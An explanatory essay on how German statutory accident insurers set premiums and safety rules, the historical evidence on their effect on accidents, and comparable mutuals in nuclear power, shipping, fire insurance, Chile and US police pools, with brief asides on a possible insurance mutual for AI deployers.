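The new machine costs more than it saves, so no mill should buy it. The railings and the slower drive together cost a mill 800 marks a year and save 2,000. But when ten mills share the cost of accidents, each goes without them, because if only one mill bought them, it would spend 800 marks and get back 200. If all ten bought them, every mill would be 1,200 marks a year better off.

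A real BG spreads costs over far more than ten members. If a worker in the ten-person bakery has an accident that costs BGN €100,000, the bakery's share of the extra cost is about 58 cents, so any real financial pressure on the bakery has to come from the surcharge or discount.

The tariff adds a delay. BG ETEM's new figures apply from January 2027, use accidents from 2021 to 2024, and can stay in force for six years. An electrician's premium for 2032 may therefore depend partly on accidents in 2021, and an improvement that the whole trade made in 2025 might not lower its class figure until 2033. The delay was longer in the Empire, because the Imperial Insurance Office insisted that each BG use all its data since it was founded. A smelting BG complained in 1915 that its figures did not reflect electricity, new machines or its own success in preventing accidents.

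Because premiums depended on wages, a firm could cut its premium at once by replacing workers with machines. This gave employers a reason to employ fewer of the people the insurance was meant to protect.

### How finer classes and surcharges restore part of it

If a BG splits a large class into smaller ones, each firm has more influence on its own class figure. In the example, a mill that shares costs with only two others keeps a third of what it saves, and the railings become worth buying. Smaller classes can also group firms with similar risks. In 1897 the smelting and rolling-mill BG of the Rhineland and Westphalia gave non-iron smelters and gun drillers the same figure, 35. By its own statistics the smelters should have had 25 and the gun drillers 56, so the smelters were paying for the gun drillers' accidents.

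This BG had only six classes at the time. The Imperial Insurance Office asked for 26 in the tariff that began in 1900, then offered to accept 13, but the BG refused both and adopted seven. Its chairman called the pressure interference with self-government. In 1910 the BG adopted 33 classes and defended them with the Office's own arguments. An iron and steel BG in southern Germany reached 69. BGN's 12 classes look coarse by comparison, but BGN also uses surcharges and discounts, which the older BGs mostly avoided.

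Surcharges give each firm a reason to prevent its own accidents. In the last column of the table, each mill pays a surcharge equal to 60% of its own accident costs, and the ten mills split the rest equally. A mill that prevents 1,000 marks of costs saves 600 marks in surcharge and a tenth of the remaining 400, or 640 marks in total. The mill in this example therefore buys every worthwhile precaution, even though the other mills still cover 36% of its accident costs.

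The 60% figure is plausible, since the surcharge of €22,690 in the court case was 60% of what the BG spent on the accident in 2012. But the BG had also begun to pay a pension, so the surcharge may be a much smaller share of the final cost.

### Why BGs don't charge each firm for its own accidents

A 100% surcharge would give a firm the full incentive to prevent accidents but leave it with no insurance. BGN mentions one patient whose treatment has cost about €900,000 so far, which is nearly 190 years of premiums for the ten-person bakery. BGN says it uses large classes because a small firm runs a high risk of costs it could not pay alone.

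A small firm's accident record is largely chance. This remains a problem for a BG even if it limits the amounts at stake, as it does for BG BAU when it chooses firms to advise. At the average rate for its trade, the ten-person bakery has an accident about once every three and a half years, and one that leads to a new pension about once in 200 years. It has roughly a 75% chance of going a year without an accident, and a bakery twice as dangerous still has a 57% chance.

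Restaurants and hotels are harder still to judge. The average one has six full-time workers and an accident about every eight years. (A deployer mutual would have the same trouble with AI failures that are rare but serious.)

Premiums are easier to set for large firms because their own accident records are good evidence of how safe they are. A bakery company with 1,000 workers can expect about 28 accidents a year, usually between 18 and 39, while one twice as dangerous can expect about 56. Large firms can also afford to pay for more of their accidents. A sensible scheme would therefore give a firm's own record more weight as the firm gets bigger.

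BGs could also look at a small firm's record over more years. But after 20 years the owner, the staff and the ovens may all have changed. The same problem arose with whole trades. The Imperial Insurance Office defended its use of old data by citing the law of large numbers, but Guinnane and Streb reply that old accidents are a poor guide once the work itself has changed.

The other difficulty is that once an accident can cost an employer thousands of euros in surcharges, the employer gains if nobody reports it. Deaths are very hard to hide, and a badly injured worker will want a pension, but minor injuries are easier to conceal. Guinnane and Streb distrust the Empire's figures for minor accidents because a bruised worker might shrug off the injury, or the employer might give him the rest of the day off and file nothing. A firm that doesn't report injuries gets a lower premium without being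 any safer, and its BG loses the information it needs to calculate class figures and notice new dangers.

Prevention rules avoid some of these problems, because an inspector can check whether a small mill has covered its transmission belts even if the mill has never reported an accident. The Imperial Insurance Office pressed the BGs for finer tariffs, but it also relied increasingly on prevention rules.

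## Have their rules and premiums reduced accidents?

The BGs' rules and premiums have probably reduced accidents, though the evidence is better for inspection than for premiums. Most of what economists know about the BGs' own effect comes from Guinnane and Streb, who collected annual figures on 68 industrial BGs for the years 1885 to 1914. Work in Germany has become far safer since then, but the later figures do not show how much of the improvement the BGs caused.

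### Accidents in the Empire

The system failed by the most obvious measure, the accident rate. The rate rose steadily and began to fall only after 1907. In 1914 the BGs still recorded 9.7 accidents per 1,000 workers, more than double the rate at the start. The rate was 2.5 in textile mills and 18.1 on building sites.

Serious accidents, which left a worker permanently unable to do some or all work, fell by about half between the mid-1890s and 1914. Deaths declined slowly, by an average of 0.0036 per 1,000 workers a year, or about one per 10,000 workers over the whole period. Minor accidents rose by more than serious accidents and deaths fell, so accidents increased overall.

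Faster growth in dangerous industries seems to explain little of the rising total. Steel was much more dangerous than textiles and was hiring faster, but when Guinnane and Streb recalculated the national rate as if every BG had kept its 1886 share of the workforce, the result hardly changed.

Another possible explanation is that the same accidents did less damage. A guard on a saw might turn a lost hand into a bad cut, which would move the accident from "serious" to "minor" without reducing the total. The figures fit this quite well, since when serious accidents in a BG fell by 10%, its minor accidents rose by about 4.5%. There was no sign of a similar shift from deaths to serious injuries.

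Better record-keeping could also explain the rise, since minor injuries were easy to leave unreported. Serious ones were harder to play down, because an injured worker could challenge the classification before an arbitration panel. The figures for deaths and serious accidents are therefore more reliable, and both were falling.

### How the Imperial Insurance Office pressed the BGs

Many BGs resisted the finer risk classes that the Imperial Insurance Office wanted. In the 1880s the average BG had only 6.6 classes. The class figures in the Rhenish-Westphalian smelting BG's 1886 tariff ran from 25 for lime works to 100 for iron bridge works. But firms employing 87% of the BG's workers were in three classes in the middle, with figures of 35, 50 and 65.

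This BG refused 26 classes in 1899, then adopted 33 in 1910. In 1899 the board conceded that more classes would match firms' accident records better, but refused them for the sake of the tariff's "overall structure". Twelve days later the chairman told members that the Office's "purely mechanical procedure" ignored their practical experience.

When the BG changed its classes, it gave examples of members that the old ones had mischarged. Coal gas works had been paying on a figure of 25 when their accidents justified 17.7, while iron foundries had been paying on 35 when theirs justified 41. The BG already had enough accident records in 1899 to distinguish between members more finely than it did.

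The chairman was partly right. Small classes have few accidents, so their figures vary a lot from year to year, and someone who knows the trade may be able to tell a dangerous process from a bad year. But boards also found it hard to charge their most powerful members what they cost. An engineering BG in the same region kept three kinds of machine builder in one class until 1918, then split them into three classes with very different figures.

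The Office could press the BGs because no tariff took effect without its approval. The pressure worked slowly, but by 1914 the average number of classes had nearly quadrupled since 1885, and the gap between the highest and lowest figures had grown even more.

The Office also studied accidents and passed on what it learned. In a circular of June 1890, it reported that almost a quarter of serious machinery accidents happened at transmission belts and gears. Belts had caught 269 workers and gear wheels 731, and most of those wheels had no cover. The Office recommended covers and railings, and a rule that workers change a belt only when the machine is off or running slowly. A manager would have struggled to find this pattern alone, since a single factory might have one such accident in several years.

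Between 1900 and 1914, BGs nearly doubled the share of contributions they spent on writing and enforcing rules, mostly on inspectors' salaries. Fines remained tiny. In 1913 the average BG collected almost 6,000 marks in fines, or 51 marks for every million marks of wages. Income from fines even fell slightly as inspection grew. Guinnane and Streb suggest that firms broke fewer rules because they had become surer of being caught, although more lenient inspectors would have produced the same decline.

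### Did BGs that did more have fewer accidents?

Comparing one BG with another would not show whether inspectors reduce accidents. Construction BGs might employ many inspectors because building sites are dangerous, which would make inspectors appear to increase accidents.

Guinnane and Streb instead compared each BG with itself over time, a method called fixed effects. For example, if a construction BG raised its inspection spending in 1905 by more than other BGs did, the method tests whether its accident rate then fell by more than theirs. This removes the effects of anything permanent about construction and of anything that affected every BG in the same year, such as a boom.

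They looked at three things a BG could change:

- the number of risk classes in its tariff
- the span of the tariff, meaning the highest class figure divided by the lowest
- what it spent each year on inspection and enforcement.

Data on enforcement spending covered all 68 BGs and gave 1,943 annual observations. Data on classes and spans came from old files in the federal archives, and the estimates that use them are based on 1,411 observations from 49 BGs. All the estimates also control for a BG's size and average wage.

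When a BG spent more on enforcement, its fatal and serious accidents fell. Neither the number of classes nor the span was clearly related to accidents of any kind.

Fixed-effects estimates can still be biased if accidents influence policy. A BG that has a run of bad years may respond by hiring inspectors or splitting its classes. More inspectors would then appear alongside more accidents, and the estimate would understate how much the inspectors reduced accidents.

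The usual remedy is an instrumental variable, which affects accidents only by changing the policy. The study's main instrument was the number of old accidents for which a BG was still paying during its previous tariff. A BG with large payments for old accidents has a reason to revise its tariff, but the method works only if those payments do not affect current accidents in any other way. Because a tariff's classes stay fixed for several years, this part of the study uses averages over each tariff period, which leaves 271 observations for classes and 326 for enforcement.

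This method gave much larger effects for risk classes. The table's ranges are approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Change by the BG | Fatal accidents | Serious accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more risk classes | 7.9% fewer (range 1% to 15%) | 12.2% fewer (range 2% to 22%) |
| 10% more enforcement spending | 1.5% fewer (range 0.3% to 2.7%) | 1.8% fewer (range 0.8% to 2.8%) |

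The two rows do not represent equal effort. A BG with 20 classes can add two more at the next revision with some paperwork and argument, but to increase enforcement by 10%, it has to hire people every year.

The span of the tariff again made no measurable difference.

### Why the estimate for risk classes is doubtful

The result for risk classes depends on instruments that Guinnane and Streb acknowledge are probably weak for both classes and span. A weak instrument barely predicts the policy, so chance variation in the data can produce a large estimate. By Guinnane and Streb's figures, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time could give one 10% to 15% of the time. The instruments predict enforcement spending much better.

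The estimated effect is also implausibly large. The average BG had about 18 more classes in 1914 than in the 1880s. The estimate implies that these classes prevented almost six deaths a year per 10,000 workers, but the actual decline was about one. For both figures to be right, something else would have had to make work far deadlier in the same years. This supports Guinnane and Streb's warning against applying their percentages far beyond the average BG.

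It is also unclear how finer classes could have reduced accidents so much, because BGs spread the cost of each accident across so many firms. In 1914 the average iron and steel BG had about 6,000 establishments. If these were divided evenly among 33 classes, each class would have had more than 180, and a typical owner would have kept about half a percent of whatever his precautions saved. Perhaps owners overestimated how much their own premiums would fall, or perhaps the BGs that refined their tariffs were also the ones whose boards had begun to take safety seriously. In the second case, the boards' concern for safety would explain both the finer classes and the drop in accidents.

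The paper also has two apparent inconsistencies. The second instrument is the number of insured workers in the main text but income from fines in the appendix. According to one note, fixed-effects estimates on the tariff-period data are similar to the annual results, which show no effect of classes. According to another, the large instrumental estimates for classes are similar to those from the same data without instruments. These two notes seem to contradict each other.

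Another worry is that old accidents may predict new ones for reasons other than policy. Guinnane and Streb argue that the instruments are valid because they come from an earlier period and the estimates already allow for permanent differences between BGs. But danger can also change slowly. If a trade brought in a risky process in 1895 and was still getting rid of it in 1905, a large stock of old accidents would predict a later fall whatever the BG did.

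The finding on enforcement is more reliable, because both methods produce it and the instruments are better. It does not separate the effect of the rules from the effect of inspection, since the money mostly paid for inspectors, who enforced the rules, and the rules might have done little without them.

In the instrumental-variable estimates, more enforcement also went with a rise in minor accidents about equal to the fall in serious ones, so the total stayed about the same. Safety guards may have made injuries milder, or inspectors may have made firms record injuries they previously ignored. Either would be an improvement, but a member who looked only at the total would conclude that paying for inspectors achieved nothing.

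The statistics cannot measure what the Imperial Insurance Office achieved, because it pressed all the BGs and the method removes whatever affected them all in the same year. The case for state pressure rests on the letters, which show that the Office spent a decade asking for finer tariffs and that BGs gave way. If finer tariffs did little to reduce accidents, much of the Office's effort in that decade was misdirected.

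All these percentages come from *Incentives that Saved Lives*, a 2012 discussion paper that Yale circulated as preliminary work. The journal version (Guinnane and Streb, 2015) has a more cautious title, *Incentives That (Could Have) Saved Lives*, and its abstract drops the claim that even the BGs' flawed tools were "powerful". The main conclusion of both versions is that the BGs would have reduced accidents earlier and by more if they had used their rules and premiums more consistently. The direction of the effects is thus more secure than the 2012 percentages.

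Guinnane and Streb argue that even a perfectly designed tariff would have charged firms only what accidents cost the BG. That was less than accidents cost the worker, because the 1884 law capped compensation and ruled out punitive damages. They think the Office turned to rules because it wanted safer factories than such a tariff would have produced.

### Accidents in Germany today

Fatal work accidents in Germany fell from 825 in 2000 to 519 in 2010. The provisional number for 2025 was 335 (Pappelbaum 2026, *Sicherheit und Gesundheit als Resilienzfaktor*). Reportable accidents, now defined as those that keep someone off work for more than three days, also fell, from 783,426 in 2023 to 754,660 in 2024 (DGUV, *Meldepflichtige Arbeitsunfälle*), and the provisional count for 2025 was 730,598.

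BDA, the German employers' federation, notes in *Occupational health and safety and workplace health promotion* that Germany has fewer work accidents than the EU average, and concludes that spending by employers and insurers has "paid off". This may be true, but BDA does not estimate how many accidents Germany would have had without that spending.

Countries without BGs have also become safer. *Work Grows Safer*, from HumanProgress, a website that promotes good news about long-run progress, reports that American work deaths fell by 95% between 1913 and 2015. The possible causes it discusses include trade unions and a tighter labour market that let workers leave dangerous employers. Machines have also taken over many of the most dangerous jobs.

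Germany's average accident rate can fall without any workplace becoming safer if employment shifts toward safer sectors. BG BAU recorded 43 accidents per 1,000 full-time workers in 2025. The health and welfare insurer BGW recorded 14.0, according to its *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), and its members had added about 428,000 full-time workers since 2021. If 100,000 people moved from jobs with BG BAU's accident rate to jobs with BGW's, Germany would have about 2,900 fewer accidents a year, a tenth of the national fall between 2023 and 2024. Such shifts explained little in the German Empire, but they may explain more today.

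People may also simply work less. ASU's *Unfallrisiko bei der Arbeit 2024 erneut zurückgegangen* (2025) reports that accidents fell by 3.8% in 2024 but that the rate per full-time worker fell by only 2.3%. The rest of the decline came from a smaller amount of work. The average BG premium fell as well, to €1.09 per €100 of wages, so a higher general price of insurance cannot have caused the improvement. (Surcharges on individual firms might still have contributed.)

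Commuting accidents offer a rough comparison with accidents at work. German accident insurance covers them, but BG inspectors can do little about icy pavements and bad drivers, and surcharges generally don't count them. If the BGs were the main reason for the recent decline in work accidents, those accidents should fall faster than commuting accidents. In 2024 commuting accidents fell faster, by 6.0%, according to Fiedler (2025), in *Weniger Arbeitsunfälle und sinkendes Unfallrisiko*. More recently, work accidents have continued to fall while commuting accidents have risen, as the news agency dpa reported in *Mehr Unfälle bei Weg zu Schule und Arbeit*. The results for the two years conflict, and weather or working from home could explain either, so they don't show whether the BGs were the main reason for the decline.

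Results for individual BGs are even noisier. In 2024 accidents fell by 10.1% at the transport BG and 1.7% at BGN, but rose by 3.8% at the public-sector insurers, which have the same power to make rules. The quality of prevention is unlikely to have changed so differently across these insurers in one year.

Deaths are the most reliably recorded accidents, but a single BG has too few in a year to show whether its prevention work is succeeding. At the raw materials and chemicals insurer BG RCI, accidents fell from 17.0 to 16.0 per 1,000 full-time workers in 2025, according to its *Jahresbericht 2025*, but deaths rose from 9 to 14. BG ETEM's accident rate fell 5.8%, while deaths rose from 22 to 28, according to its own *Jahresbericht 2025*. Chance alone could easily produce either increase in deaths. To find out whether a new rule saved lives, a BG would have to wait many years or, better, introduce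 the rule in some firms before others.

### Inspections and premiums in other countries

California has come closer to a proper experiment, because its state safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, and showed no sign of losing jobs or sales as a result.

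The inspections were random, so this is much stronger evidence than a comparison over time. The inspectors worked for the state, not an insurer, but a BG inspector does much the same job.

*A Systematic Literature Review of the Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Regulatory Enforcement* (Tompa et al., 2016) found strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries when they lead to penalties, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. BG inspectors prefer to begin with advice, and this evidence suggests that the advice may work partly because an order or a fine can follow.

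Research on premiums supports the theory, but not conclusively. A review by Tompa, Trevithick and McLeod (2007) found moderate evidence that injuries fall when premiums depend more closely on a firm's own record. Economists broadly agree that wages, insurance premiums and regulation each push employers to spend money on safety, but they have found it much harder to establish how many injuries that spending prevents.

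One reason is that researchers often have to count injuries by insurance claims, so an injury that a firm hides lowers the count as much as one it prevents.

Companies can leave a large share of injuries out of their official records. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the injuries that 38 contractors in the American construction industry recorded with those they should have recorded. Contractors left out 47% of injuries where workers thought management took safety seriously, and 81% where workers thought it did not.

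Suppose a careful contractor has 10 injuries in a year and a careless one of the same size has 30. If the careful firm records about half of its injuries and the careless firm about a fifth, they record about five and six. An insurer that set surcharges by recorded injuries would charge them nearly the same, and might well inspect neither.

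## How do mutuals in nuclear power, shipping and other industries enforce safety?

Mutuals in other industries have less legal power than a BG. Most cannot fine a member or order it to stop work, and members can usually leave. These mutuals rely on the price of cover, the threat of withdrawing it, and pressure from other members.

| Scheme | Who must join | Who writes the rules | Who inspects | What happens to a bad member |
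|---|---|---|---|---|
| German BGs | Every private employer in the sector | The BG, with the ministry's approval | BG and state inspectors | Orders, fines and surcharges, but not expulsion |
| US nuclear plants | Nobody by law, but the insurer expects it | An industry institute | The institute, with staff from other plants, and the federal regulator | Pressure from other chief executives and a higher premium; the regulator can close the plant |
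| Shipping clubs | Nobody, though most large ships need liability cover from someone | Mainly governments and classification societies | Classification societies, clubs and port authorities | Higher contributions or loss of cover |
| Factory mutuals | Nobody | The mutual's engineers | The mutual's engineers | Higher premium or loss of cover |
| Chile's accident insurers | Every employer, but it can choose its insurer | Mainly the state | The insurer and state inspectors | Higher premium, and fines from the state |
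| US police pools | Nobody | The pool suggests policies and police departments adopt them | Pool staff | Higher contributions, conditions or loss of cover |

### Nuclear power's institute and insurer

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, as well as obey stricter federal ones. That December, nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit.

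INPO sets standards and inspects plants, but does not insure anyone. The utilities own a separate mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which charges premiums and covers damage to their own plants, decontamination and losses from outages. Together, INPO and NEIL do most of what a BG does.

No law requires a utility to join INPO, but every company licensed to run or build a US nuclear plant has always belonged, partly because of NEIL. In *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report, the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill examined INPO as a possible model for oil companies. It explained that NEIL's members must belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight from elsewhere. None had ever tried to leave INPO, and if one did, NEIL's board would quickly discuss cancelling its cover. NEIL insures the property of essentially all US nuclear utilities, according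 to Captive International's *AM Best gives Nuclear Electric Insurance Excellent rating* (2019), so a utility would struggle to replace that cover.

### How INPO inspects a plant

INPO writes its standards with the utilities' help. The standards cover 15 areas of a plant's work and generally exceed legal requirements. INPO also studies accidents and near misses and sends its recommendations to every member, much as the Imperial Insurance Office did with its circular on transmission belts.

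In 2011 an inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two writing and reviewing the report. They also watched the operators handle emergencies in a simulator.

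INPO has since begun to spend less time on its best plants. It describes the new system in a January 2025 account published by the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A team still visits each plant about every two years, but full reviews by 18 to 25 people now alternate with visits by teams as small as four. Between visits, an INPO employee monitors data from about six plants for early signs of decline. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive says that just under 70% of the plants INPO oversees get only the lightest monitoring. INPO wants to raise this to 90% by 2030.

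When inspectors find a serious gap, they record it and its causes. The plant plans how to close the gap, and INPO checks that the plant has closed it.

INPO can give its members more attention than any BG can. It has about 375 people, including those on loan, and a budget of about $110 million. The United States has 95 reactors, though INPO also works with some foreign plants. BG BAU, by comparison, has one adviser for roughly every 500 firms with employees. INPO also matches the industry's salaries, so it can hire inspectors who know as much as the people they inspect.

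### Grades, premiums and peer pressure

INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. In 2011 about 40% of plants had a 1, slightly more had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. A 5 means the plant has to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

INPO doesn't make the grades public, but at a conference each year, usually in November, its president takes the utilities' chief executives into a private room and tells them how every plant did. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At dinner, in front of everyone else, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. One chief executive said the meeting gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". Other companies may then offer to lend that plant staff.

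INPO keeps the grades secret so that plant workers will speak frankly to inspectors, but this means outsiders cannot check whether plants with bad grades later have more trouble.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) charges plants less if they get good grades from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 2011, NEIL's staff could read the grades only at INPO's office, but NEIL's members have since told INPO to send NEIL copies of the reports. NEIL also has its own panel of nuclear engineers, according to Captive International.

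Serious nuclear accidents are so rare that an insurer can learn little about a plant's safety from its past losses. A mutual can instead grade plants by inspection and charge careless ones higher premiums before anything goes wrong. A mutual for AI deployers could set premiums the same way if its inspectors could recognise careless use of AI.

The executives have good reason to care about each other's plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known study of INPO, describes a fragmented industry before Three Mile Island, in which each utility behaved like an "island unto itself". The executives learned from the accident that the worst plant could ruin the rest. They were reminded again in 2011, when the Fukushima accident in Japan spurred Germany to close its own nuclear plants (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

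Nuclear plant operators also share the cost of each other's accidents. ANI, a group of 21 insurers, sells them liability cover of up to $500 million. If an accident costs more, a second policy covers the rest. Under the policy form in eCFR's *§ 140.109 Appendix I*, this second policy is funded mainly by premiums that insurers collect from operators after the accident. A careful utility in Illinois would therefore help pay for such an accident in Georgia. NEIL can likewise charge each member up to ten times its annual premium after a bad year, though it has never had to. It requires members to have a good credit rating or put up collateral so that they can pay.

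Finally, a safe nuclear plant makes more money. An INPO executive told Camacho that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Unlike a mill that shares its accident costs, a utility that avoids a shutdown keeps much of the benefit.

### What the federal regulator adds

INPO's reputation for toughness comes largely from its dealings with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including workers asleep on the job. The institute sent letters, held meetings and inspected again, but the utility, Philadelphia Electric, did not do enough to fix the problems.

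The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When the utility submitted a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. Drawing on Rees, Trout (2024) explains in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that INPO did this by breaking with its usual secrecy and taking the warnings that managers had ignored to the utility's board and the NRC.

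In this case, INPO helped remove the managers of a large company, but this took more than three years and required a regulator that could close the plant. INPO's own last resort is to suspend a utility's membership.

The NRC inspects plants for compliance with federal law and sorts them into five public categories, the worst of which requires a shutdown. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in the best category for 2025 and the other five in the second. If INPO learns that a utility has broken federal rules, it tells the utility's managers to report the violation and makes sure the NRC finds out if they don't.

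The NRC in turn relies on operating data that INPO collects and on an INPO-run board to accredit the utilities' training programmes. Five people decide each case, and three of them must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's inspections were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

Nieh has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer federal inspections. The NRC has proposed cutting its standard inspection procedures from 47 to 30. If utilities obey INPO partly because they fear the NRC, the cuts could weaken INPO as well as the NRC.

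Reactor start-ups can choose whether to join INPO. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to a framework that INPO had developed for larger reactors. Most of these companies have never run a plant, so they have not yet seen what INPO's work does for reliability. Insurers may eventually push them to join, as NEIL does with utilities.

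### How much safer has INPO made nuclear plants?

US reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal (2010). Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. Rees considers INPO a surprising success, and the oil-spill commission thought INPO had helped.

It is hard to say how much INPO has improved safety, because every utility joined, leaving no American plants outside it for comparison. The NRC also changed its methods over the same period. In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), even NEI, the industry's trade body, lists INPO as only one of several causes of the improvement.

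Changes in ownership are a rival explanation with better evidence. From the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete on the electricity market. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at these reactors with changes at those that utilities kept, and found that safety improved after the sales. INPO oversaw both groups, so its work alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The new owners probably had more to lose from an outage. In a summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), Hausman claims only that safety did not get worse and may have improved. The sales also cannot explain any safety gains in the 1980s.

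INPO has missed problems too. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, called it the most serious safety issue at a commercial plant since Three Mile Island. An NRC task force concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC had not properly reviewed relevant operating experience, and spreading that kind of experience is one of INPO's main jobs.

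Critics disagree about whether INPO is too soft or too strict. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants with too little scepticism and asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, thinks the big utilities control INPO and that it has become a bloated monopoly with no reason to consider costs. Both criticisms could be right, since a club of large companies might go easy on its members while imposing paperwork that small newcomers cannot afford.

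### Shipping: sharing claims and relying on other people's inspectors

Shipowners insure their liabilities through protection and indemnity clubs, mutuals that date from the nineteenth century. If a ship spills oil, injures a sailor or has to be cleared from a channel, the owner's club pays. The twelve clubs in the International Group cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

International conventions and EU law require many ships to carry liability insurance, but owners can choose their club or insure elsewhere. An owner pays a contribution, or call, at the start of the year. If claims are higher than the club expected, it can make a supplementary call. An owner who leaves may have to pay a release call towards claims that have not yet come in, so leaving does not necessarily spare the owner the cost of a bad year.

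The clubs also share large claims. In recent years each club has paid the first $10 million of a claim, and the group has shared the part between $10 million and $100 million. If removing a wreck costs $60 million, the owner's club pays $10 million and all twelve split the other $50 million. The group buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, against larger claims. Because the clubs share claims, one that accepts rusty ships costs its rivals money, and the formula for splitting claims takes account of each club's past record. The group also limits how far clubs can undercut each other to win members, which makes it easier for a club to be strict.

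Shipping mutuals, known as clubs, inspect some ships themselves, especially older ones whose owners apply to join. For most technical matters they depend on classification societies, private bodies such as Lloyd's Register and DNV that write standards for hulls and machinery and survey ships against them. Clubs generally require a ship to keep its certification from a society, known as its class. An owner who ignores a society's demands for repairs can lose both the ship's class and its insurance cover.

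Relying on classification societies saves the clubs from employing thousands of surveyors, but the shipowner chooses the society, pays its fees and can move to another if the first is too demanding. The tanker *Erika* was certified by an Italian society when it broke up off Brittany in 1999 and polluted the French coast. French courts later convicted the society, along with the ship's owner and others. A deployer mutual that relied on outside AI auditors would have the same problem if its members chose and paid them.

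Clubs can refuse to renew a bad owner's cover, and many ports and charterers will not deal with a ship that lacks cover. But this threat works only while owners need the clubs. Since 2022, hundreds of ageing tankers carrying Russian oil have sailed without cover from the International Group, many of them insured by obscure companies instead. The clubs therefore cannot inspect the owners they would most like to inspect.

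### Factory mutuals: admitting only safe members

In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a textile mill owner in Rhode Island, asked his insurer for a lower premium because he had made his mill safer against fire. The insurer refused, so Allen and other mill owners founded a mutual. More followed, and the "factory mutuals" eventually merged into the company now called FM.

The mill mutuals enforced safety mainly by choosing members carefully. A mill had to meet the mutual's standards to join, and engineers returned to check that it still did. The mutuals promoted thick timber floors that burned slowly and, later, automatic sprinklers. FM still sends engineers to its customers' factories, publishes detailed standards and tests fire equipment. If a customer won't install sprinklers, FM cannot force it to, but it can charge more or decline to insure the building.

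Other insurers have also found it useful to write technical standards. In 1894, insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new hazards of electricity (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*).

The factory mutuals turned away the mills most likely to burn, so their low losses are not proof that their engineers prevented many fires. A compulsory mutual has to insure those mills too, and can reduce its losses only by making them safer.

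Mill owners also had unusually strong reasons to listen, because an owner whose mill burned down lost customers and months of production, and insurance might not cover all of it. By contrast, the patient suffers most of the harm when a hospital's AI model misses a tumour.

### Chile: compulsory insurance with a choice of insurer

Chile offers a rough test of whether the insurer needs a monopoly in its sector. A 1968 law made workers' accident insurance compulsory, as it is in Germany, but employers can choose among three private non-profit mutuals and a state institute. All three mutuals take members from many sectors, and the largest, ACHS, covers more than 2.6 million workers at over 73,000 employers.

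Competition could easily have led Chile's mutuals to cut prices and avoid difficult conversations about safety, but the law prevents them from cutting prices. The state sets a basic premium and an additional premium for each type of activity, and adjusts the additional premium every two years to the employer's own record. The mutuals therefore compete for members through their hospitals, training and advice rather than on price.

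The mutuals can prescribe safety measures to a member, and a member that ignores them risks a surcharge. But government departments write most of the general safety rules, and state inspectors impose the fines.

A compulsory scheme can combine insurance with prevention without giving each sector a single insurer, as long as someone else fixes prices and writes the rules. If a mutual in a system like Chile's wrote its own strict rules, employers who disliked them could move to a rival. The mutual would also see only some of the sector's accidents. These two problems are the better argument for a sector monopoly, and they apply to rules more than to premiums.

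Evidence from Chile cannot settle how well the mutuals prevent accidents. Comparing them with each other or with the state institute is misleading because they insure different employers. A mutual that insures many banks and few building firms will have fewer accidents even if its advice is useless.

### Police pools: rules for people's judgement

Guards and sprinklers are easy to inspect, but many risks of using AI come from people's decisions, such as when to trust a model. Police work has a similar problem, since the most expensive claims often come from an officer's decision to shoot, search someone or chase a car.

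Many small American towns insure against claims over their police through risk pools, which work like mutuals for local governments. Large cities often pay claims themselves, so the pools do not cover many of the biggest police departments. Pools offer their members model policies, training and audits. They can charge more to a department with many claims, or make its cover depend on improvements.

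To be useful, the rules of a pool that insures police must be more specific than "use good judgement". The pool can require officers to break off a chase if the driver is wanted only for a traffic offence, and then check the chase reports to see whether they did. Requiring a radiologist to read every X-ray that an AI model marks as clear works the same way. Neither rule guarantees a good decision, but both reduce the opportunities for a bad one, and an inspector can check whether they were followed.

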